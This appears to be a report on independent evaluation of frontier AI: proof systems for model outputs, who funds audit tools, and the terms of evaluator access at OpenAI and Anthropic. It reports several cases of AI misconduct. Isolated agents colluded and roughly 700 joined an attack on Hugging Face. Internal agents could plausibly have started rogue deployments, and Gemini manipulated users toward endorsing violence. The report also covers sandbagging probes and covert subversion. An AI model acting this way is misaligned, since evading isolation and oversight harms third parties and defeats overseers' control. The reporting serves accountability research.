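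zkLLM, a system by Sun, Li and Zhang, brought proofs to large language models and handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a milestone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. The 2026 paper also offers a much faster check that samples parts of the calculation, but those parts include some of the model's weights, which a developer of a closed model would not want to share.

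*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for models the size of GPT-2. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that this system takes about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. Sable is Solberg's own system, which proves entire replies from models with about 32 billion parameters.

The largest model used in such proofs so far is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. With Maverick, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to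 Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model | Task | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | One training step on one image | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds | 9 kB | 0.01 seconds |
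| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

Proving is still far slower than running the model. Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, it takes about 94 times as much. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but this can't be compared with FlashProve's ratios because Solberg's baseline is a purpose-built engine.

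An overhead of this size probably rules out a proof for every reply to every customer, but tests are much smaller. At nine seconds each, 1,000 short questions would occupy one GPU for about two and a half hours. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or $64 for 1,000 of them. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so a developer could run fewer than 20 tests of this size before that happened.

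### The proof covers a copy

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which results vary slightly with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so both Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a copy of the model that runs on integer arithmetic.

The copy is close to the original but not identical. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the two had the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the copies scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's copy differed from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

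These differences add up over a reply. If disagreements occurred independently at 6.8 per cent of positions, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest developer would therefore fail a strict check on replies it had already served. FlashProve also has a looser check, which gives less assurance.

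For a benchmark, the developer can run the integer copy from the start and prove its score. Someone then has to show that the copy behaves like the product, as with the compressed Llama model in the enclave trial. Similar scores on general knowledge are weak evidence that the two match on a rare and dangerous ability.

Song (2026) tries to do without the copy in *FlashProve-Next*. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name. FlashProve-Next records the model's ordinary floating-point calculations and proves that a random sample of them is correct to within normal rounding error. If half the calculation is wrong, each sample has a one-in-two chance of missing the problem, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵, and even someone who tries to cheat 2⁶⁴ times has almost no chance of succeeding.

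By default, however, this scheme tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the tokens. That is enough to catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model, since nearly all of the calculation would then be wrong. It is too loose for test results, because a developer could let the model reason at length and then change the single letter that gives its final answer. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the altered letter would still go undetected.

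### A valid proof of a bad test

A proof shows that a calculation took place, not that the test was a good one. South and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to do well on particular benchmarks and then serves that same model. Every proof would be valid even if the model were poor at everything else.

A proof of a test score also does not show that customers get the model that passed the test. Only contracts deter developers from substituting another model today, according to *NanoZK* (2026). South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual replies. The developer would still answer immediately but, if challenged, would later have to prove that the committed weights produce the same reply.

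If a developer swaps the model for one reply in 100, a customer who challenges replies at random needs about 100 challenges on average to catch it, which would cost $6.40 at Solberg's price. A successful answer shows only that the developer could have produced the reply with the right model, not that it did. South and colleagues argue that enough varied challenges make this distinction unimportant in practice. But the challenges only work if the product runs in a form that the developer can prove, so the problem of the integer copy applies here too.

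A product also contains more than one model. Song's first version doesn't cover separate classifiers or summaries that another model writes, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the safety filters were on would need further proofs.

### The completeness problem

The hardest thing to prove is that the developer left nothing out. Suppose a developer makes 20 slightly different versions of a model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a flattering score. The chance that at least one gets such a score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The developer can publish a valid proof for that version and never mention the others. It could also keep a more capable model for its own staff and never make a cryptographic commitment to it.

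Outsiders can make this harder by requiring developers to commit to one version of a model before seeing the questions, and to log every test in public. Finding a test that is missing from the log requires other evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company allocates its computing power and to interview its staff. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. At the highest of their AI Assurance Levels, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

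*Proof-of-training* lets a developer prove what data one model was trained on. In the version by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to a dataset and uses public random numbers to set the order of the examples. It starts from random weights or a published model and proves each training step in turn. An outsider then knows that the final weights came only from those starting weights and that dataset. A search of the dataset for copyrighted images therefore covers everything that went into training, apart from anything in the published starting model. This is stronger evidence than a list of data that the developer hands over. But it doesn't reveal whether somebody tampered with the data beforehand, and it doesn't cover any other model the developer may have trained.

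Cost is a much greater obstacle to proving training runs than to proving tests. If proving a training run had the same 70-fold overhead as FlashProve, the proofs for a $50 million run would cost $3.5 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient method for language models, and its code is due to be released after peer review.

### Conversations, tools and fine-tuning

Long texts take disproportionately long to prove. Solberg proved four separate texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, far short of an ordinary long conversation.

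An evaluator who chooses each question after reading the previous answer needs a chain of proofs, each tied to the conversation so far. Proving the scores takes more work. South and colleagues discuss HumanEval, a benchmark that runs code written by the model to see whether it works. To keep the code private, the developer would have to prove that the model wrote every token in the right order, and then that the code ran correctly and produced the stated output. In the virus example, no one can prove the specialists' judgement of the answers this way, because it is not a calculation.

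When a model uses tools during a test, Song's proofs can cover what it wrote after receiving a web page, but they don't show that the page was genuine. A developer that controls the test environment could make a capable model fail by returning false error messages, and the proof would still be valid. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tools or vouch for what they returned.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so each new version needs its own commitment, which FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to produce for Llama 4 Maverick. The developer would also have to prove that the new weights came from the old ones through the agreed training, with all the burdens of proof-of-training.

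Some white-box tests might be easier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method can in principle prove the result of any calculation on the weights and data, including a probe for sandbagging. An evaluator could learn what the probe found without seeing the internals, but she would need to decide beforehand what to look for.

### What a company could sell now

Proofs for fixed sets of short questions are closest to becoming a product. A start-up called Attestable is trying to build a business on such proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company announced $20 million in early funding in August 2026 and described its results as alpha, meaning an early test version. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens and also relies on integer arithmetic. Infobae reports that the company has not published its code, so outsiders can't check its speed or security.

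FlashProve's code is public, but Anthropic labels it an unmaintained research artifact. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. Its security also needs more work. The team verified the protocol with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but this guarantee doesn't cover the faster verifier meant for everyday use, although that verifier agreed with the slower, covered one on every test proof. The time it takes to make a proof might also reveal something about the model's weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later.

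Other parts still need research. FlashProve hides the weights and Sable handles long texts, but no published system yet does both on a model of this size. Researchers also need a way to prove the floating-point calculation used to serve customers, with limits strict enough for test scores, and a way to prove training with far less computation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has invited proposals for technical infrastructure to help outside evaluators get access, though not specifically for proofs.

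## Who supplies the tools today, and who pays for them?

Attestable's $20 million in early funding suggests that proof systems are a normal young industry, with investors who expect customers. Large companies gave away many of the other tools for outside testing, evaluators wrote some for their own use, and charities paid for much of the rest.

The fullest count of audit tools, in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), runs to September 2023. It covers 390 tools, 329 of them collected by October 2022. The study also included 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and non-profit newsrooms. It defines "tool" broadly enough to include both a statement of ethical principles and a program that collects posts from a website.

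| Stage of an audit | Number of tools | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms to investigate | 43–45 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184–194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12–13 | Google's AI Test Kitchen, an early way to try its models |
| Collecting data from outside | 42–43 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
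| Analysing performance | 116–126 | Fairlearn, which measures fairness |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets |
| Advocacy | 13–14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting benefit cuts made by algorithm |

Most rows show a range because the paper's table and its text give slightly different counts. The rows add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

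Tools cluster in two stages, standards and performance analysis. Many of the standards tools are documents, and only 8 per cent of them include any code or data. The closest match to access tools is transparency infrastructure, the interfaces and databases through which a system's owner gives outsiders controlled access. It makes up about 3 per cent of the collection. That share may be too high, because Ojewale and colleagues searched hardest in the categories where they had few examples. But they could only count publicly listed tools, so they would have missed private arrangements between developers and evaluators.

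Companies built 75 per cent of the transparency infrastructure tools, or about nine tools, and only 25 per cent of the group was open source. Of the tools that collect data from outside, without the owner's help, companies built 19 per cent, and 74 per cent were open source. The first group is tiny, but the difference makes sense because outsiders can write a web scraper, while only a system's owner can build in outside access. Across the whole collection, 78 per cent of tools were free and open source.

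Ojewale and colleagues also looked up the suppliers in Crunchbase, a database of company finances. The 20 best-funded had raised about $18.8 billion between them, but 90 per cent of that went to OpenAI, Databricks, OneTrust and DataRobot, which raised it to sell AI models, data platforms and compliance software. Arthur, Fiddler AI and TruEra, which had raised $60 million, $45 million and $42 million, are a better guide to how much investment audit-like software can attract. However, their products mainly help companies monitor and explain their own models, so the customers are the models' owners rather than outsiders who want to check them.

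The practitioners often built their own tools. Some found existing ones too complicated or too small for the job, and one thought that owning the test infrastructure gave their findings more weight inside the organisation. Whoever builds a tool also has to maintain it, and a journalist complained that custom scrapers "break all the time". Several interviewees wanted long-term funding for infrastructure, and one hoped for funders who would pay for maintenance as well as new projects.

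The survey's search ended in September 2023, so its findings predate most testing of frontier models. That month, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center announced that it would become a separate organisation, now METR. The survey is still useful as a record of how little access infrastructure existed when that testing began. Changes since then have differed a lot between the four classes of tool.

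### Interfaces

Developers supply the interfaces, and their commercial customers pay for them. An evaluator who uses the ordinary API is using a service that would exist without her, and she may not have to pay for it. METR, a non-profit, accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. The developer therefore covers part of the cost of the test and decides how large that part is.

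Other organizations need a donor to pay for compute. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, lists a $600,000 grant for its "compute budget" on its *Funders* page. Coefficient Giving made the grant in July 2026.

A company that provides an interface for commercial reasons can also restrict it when its business interests change. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit had begun to charge for its API and that Twitter was asking "astronomical" amounts. One auditor blamed AI companies, which were scraping both sites for training data. The auditors lost access along with the scrapers. Evaluators could similarly lose access to word probabilities if a frontier developer restricted them to prevent distillation.

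The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 would be a separate product with few possible buyers, most of them academics and non-profits. OpenMined is a dedicated supplier of tools for remote execution, but it gives its software away.

### Secure environments

For supervised work on site, the developer supplies the environment almost by definition. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave the six researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR pays its researchers with money from donors. CNBC (2026) reported that METR and other non-profit evaluators planned to use their own funding to try out parts of this arrangement.

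Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. This is a sale of outside testing to a developer, but Anthropic treats it as a stopgap. It wrote that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

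Evaluators also need secure environments of their own, because developers trust them with confidential material. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small non-profit has to pay for security from the same donations that fund its tests.

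The market for enclaves is much larger than AI testing. Cloud companies sell data processing inside enclaves, under the name *confidential computing*, to businesses with sensitive records, such as banks and hospitals. These customers pay for the encrypted memory and the attestation service. Schnabl and colleagues could build their prototype on enclaves from Amazon's cloud because Amazon was already selling them for other purposes.

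A model test requires more than these customers usually need. In the simplest commercial case, a hospital owns both the records and the program that analyses them, and wants to hide both from the cloud company. In a model test, two parties each hide something from the other, and one of them may own the machine. Somebody has to write the software that loads a very large model into the enclave, agree with the other party on the code that will run, and work out how the evaluator can grade answers that the developer must not see. This integration work must fit a particular developer's systems, so a cloud company can't simply sell it with the hardware.

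Google has now let outside organisations test one of its Gemini models in an enclave. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), attestation let the parties approve the code before encrypted questions and model weights entered Google's enclave. One of the testers was AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

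This trial was a bigger step than the earlier enclave trials on GPT-2 and a compressed Llama model, because Gemini is a closed commercial product. Some people worry that evaluators can get only an overall score out of an enclave, but in this trial AVERI could read the answers. Google is unusual among developers because its cloud business sells confidential computing, so it already employed people who know how enclaves work. Other developers would have to hire such people or persuade their cloud supplier to help. The public also learned little about Gemini, since AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score.

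### Test-running software and the people who use it

Much of the software for running tests is free. The Ojewale survey includes 98 tools with pages on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Of these, programmers had copied Scrapy, Selenium and Appium most often. Auditors borrowed all three, which were written to collect web pages and to test websites and apps. OpenAI's Evals was the most-copied program for testing language models. Evaluators can now also use Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

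Even when the software is free, evaluators have to pay for staff, test questions and computing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing models responsibly on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities would mean buying information about them on the exploit market. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 50 vulnerabilities for a test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not including the cost of running it. One frontier company suggested that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead.

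Some evaluators have raised venture capital. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, announced a $40 million round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. It builds benchmarks that measure how well models do work in particular industries. A business choosing between models has an obvious reason to pay for that information, and so does a developer that hopes to rank first. It is harder to think of a commercial customer for the virus test. The funding shows that investors expect Vals AI to find customers, which is weaker evidence of demand than sales would be.

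Donations can fund testing tools on a large scale. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for a joint project called Canary. METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. RAND (2024) announced that Canary would develop tools that all frontier developers could use to test their systems before release. It would also share its methods and tools to help new evaluators start.

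In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR named three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) and asked for about $5 million for each in 2026. By August it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times what it had asked for. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth in its yearly income if donors mean to pay the $71 million over several years.

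METR's donors, who provide nearly all of its income, include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR won't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI. So some public money already supports a private evaluator.

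METR is constrained by hiring as well as money. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC wrote about it. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A donor or government that doubled METR's budget probably wouldn't get twice as much testing next year.

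Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. Smaller evaluators rely on smaller grants. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, lists $200,000 for Apart Research, which is running a six-month task force on whether models manipulate people, and $500,000 for the research non-profit FAR.AI.

FAR.AI found that Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly to do so. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The new grant pays for evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for a consortium of the EU AI Office, so private donors are paying for tests that a public regulator intends to use.

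Developers give grants too. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* invited outsiders to propose tests for Anthropic to fund, because demand for tests was "outpacing the supply". Infrastructure was one of its three priorities. Anthropic wanted software that lets subject experts write tests without coding, better ways to check models that grade other models' answers, and trials with thousands of participants that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. These would help evaluators produce better tests but would not give them deeper access to Claude. Many of the proposed tests would measure the thresholds in Anthropic's own safety policy. The announcement gives no grant amounts.

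### A call for access tools

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023. It closed that call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. In February 2025 it opened a broader call to any applicant, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of 1 April. It still wanted harder benchmarks, and research on how to interpret them and predict capabilities, but it added access and infrastructure for outside evaluators as a third priority.

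It argued that security and outside scrutiny would come into conflict. Some companies were giving evaluators access before release, but they would probably tighten their defences as their models became more valuable and more dangerous to lose. Evaluators would then find it harder to get access, just as their results began to matter more.

Coefficient Giving divided this part of the call into three kinds of work:

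- *Access.* What is the least an auditor needs to know about a model's training to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting? What would stop outsiders from testing a model at a company with much stricter security?
- *Infrastructure.* The funder wanted more realistic isolated environments for testing agents, tools for designing automated graders, and guidance on handling dangerous or classified test material. It suggested building on Inspect.
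- *Verifiable auditing.* How much would enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption cost for a frontier model? What hardware would a model with a trillion parameters need? How could a verified test deal with a model that uses outside tools?

The call stated that "significant breakthroughs would be required" in the third area. It cited OpenMined's enclave trial and the work by South and colleagues as useful starting points.

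At up to $5 million each, the grants could pay for a good deal of research and perhaps a prototype. FlashProve and the Gemini test have since answered some of the questions about proofs and enclaves, and in both cases a developer led or hosted the work. Such grants are less suited to running a service that evaluators can rely on for years, with engineers who fix it whenever a developer changes its systems. Practitioners had described the same gap to Ojewale and colleagues. The field also depends heavily on this one funder, which paid for the benchmark grants and the access call and gave Epoch AI its largest donations. A change in its priorities would affect all of them at once.

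### What has a paying customer?

| Class of tool | Main suppliers | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Developers; OpenMined for remote execution | Commercial customers pay for the ordinary API, and developers cover the free use they allow evaluators |
| Secure environments | Developers for on-site work; cloud companies for enclaves | Businesses with sensitive data pay for enclave hardware, and developers pay to adapt their own systems |
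| Test-running software and testing | Non-profits, start-ups, consultancies, developers and governments | Donors pay for most of the work on severe risks; investors back industry benchmarks; Anthropic pays Faculty |
| Tools that prove results | Attestable; Anthropic and academic researchers | Investors and research budgets |

Customers pay for ordinary APIs to use AI and for enclave hardware to protect their records. Their demand will keep both products available whether or not anyone audits a model. Proof systems may also find customers, since a business might pay for proof that it is getting the model it ordered, and evaluators could then use the same proofs. Investors are backing that market, but it is still unproven.

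The parts that only outside evaluators need bring in much less commercial income: the research functions of an API, the work of fitting an enclave to a frontier model, and the tests for severe risks. Developers supply the first two when they choose to, and donations pay for most of the tests. The clearest exception is Faculty's contract with Anthropic, where Anthropic is both the buyer and the developer of the models Faculty will test.

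## How much access do developers give when no law compels them?

An evaluator with money and working tools still needs the developer's permission. Until recently, companies usually brought in outside reviewers only shortly before a launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. That began to change in 2026, especially after July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, though on very different terms.

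### Short tests before release

METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 19 of them in partnership with developers, and OpenAI or Anthropic took part in all 19. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. The list leaves out other evaluators' work, such as the May 2026 test of Meta's Muse Spark on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page.

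For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) got API access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. In return it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

OpenAI had already used a similar right of review. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss and described how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation to set clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. The description originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove that passage because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some of the evidence on how OpenAI responds to criticism.

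These tests are also short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

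Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by letting METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies control their own AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could approve which unpublished evidence about it appeared in the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made them hard to shut down, a conclusion no evaluator could have reached from a product on sale.

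Developers gave all of this access to organisations they had invited. A researcher with no agreement has to work from an ordinary customer account, which the developer can close. A *safe harbour* would be a promise, in a company's terms or in law, not to suspend or sue people who test a product in good faith. It would protect uninvited researchers but wouldn't give them deeper access.

### Six days at OpenAI

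In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI.

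Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their access in unusual detail. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six. It invited them back twice, first after they raised questions about how it had put together the data and then after they complained that the data was incomplete. As usual, METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

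The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. They couldn't read it all themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had closed off to its own researchers too.

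OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but did not establish whether OpenAI was responding well.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text.

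In a more worrying footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Still, the need to be invited back influenced how they wrote, even though they are capable investigators and took no fee. NPR found a milder admission in another METR report, which says that access to unreleased models and free computing give METR a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

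METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave them its internal code, documentation and access to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws they found in its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

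### Pledges, an accord and three dismissals

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, through Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, because it and Anthropic already had a joint business group to sell Anthropic's tools to large firms.

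On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC pointed out in October that nobody had settled how much access evaluators should get or whom they should report to.

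OpenAI dismissed three employees that month, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputes their account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors.

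Both accounts could be partly true, since telling an evaluator more than company rules allow breaks those rules. The public evidence doesn't show what the three shared, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach the same way in another context. Whatever the reason, dismissals like these may make other employees more cautious. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders, though this too is one side's account.

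Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is much more open. UA.News reports that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with METR's six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block these assessments and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

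So far, METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging a pattern of incidents in which the company lost control of its systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise of employee-like access.

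Apollo has the most detailed agreement. It will send six people for four months to assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- demanding tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it when OpenAI uses them internally;
- OpenAI would be able to detect reasoning about it.

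To check these claims, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), including the model's reasoning and rewards where available. It can also query versions of the models saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this access goes beyond AL1 in several respects, because Apollo can examine how training shaped the model.

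METR's assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would last about eight weeks and also look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

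Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of an independent check.

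The terms of the main arrangements in 2026 compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Outsiders | What they could see | What the developer could cut | Could they disclose the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Three, for six days on site | Messages and transcripts relevant to seven agreed questions | Any non-public information | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI, plus an overall statement |
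| Monitoring review, OpenAI | Two, for three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and staff encouraged to share information | Narrow categories such as customer data and architecture | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Material relevant to four agreed claims, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

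OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These rules allow Apollo to warn readers that its evidence has gaps, which the evaluators in the monitoring review could not do. They protect employees less, because someone who wants to report a problem must either already be on OpenAI's list or accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation.

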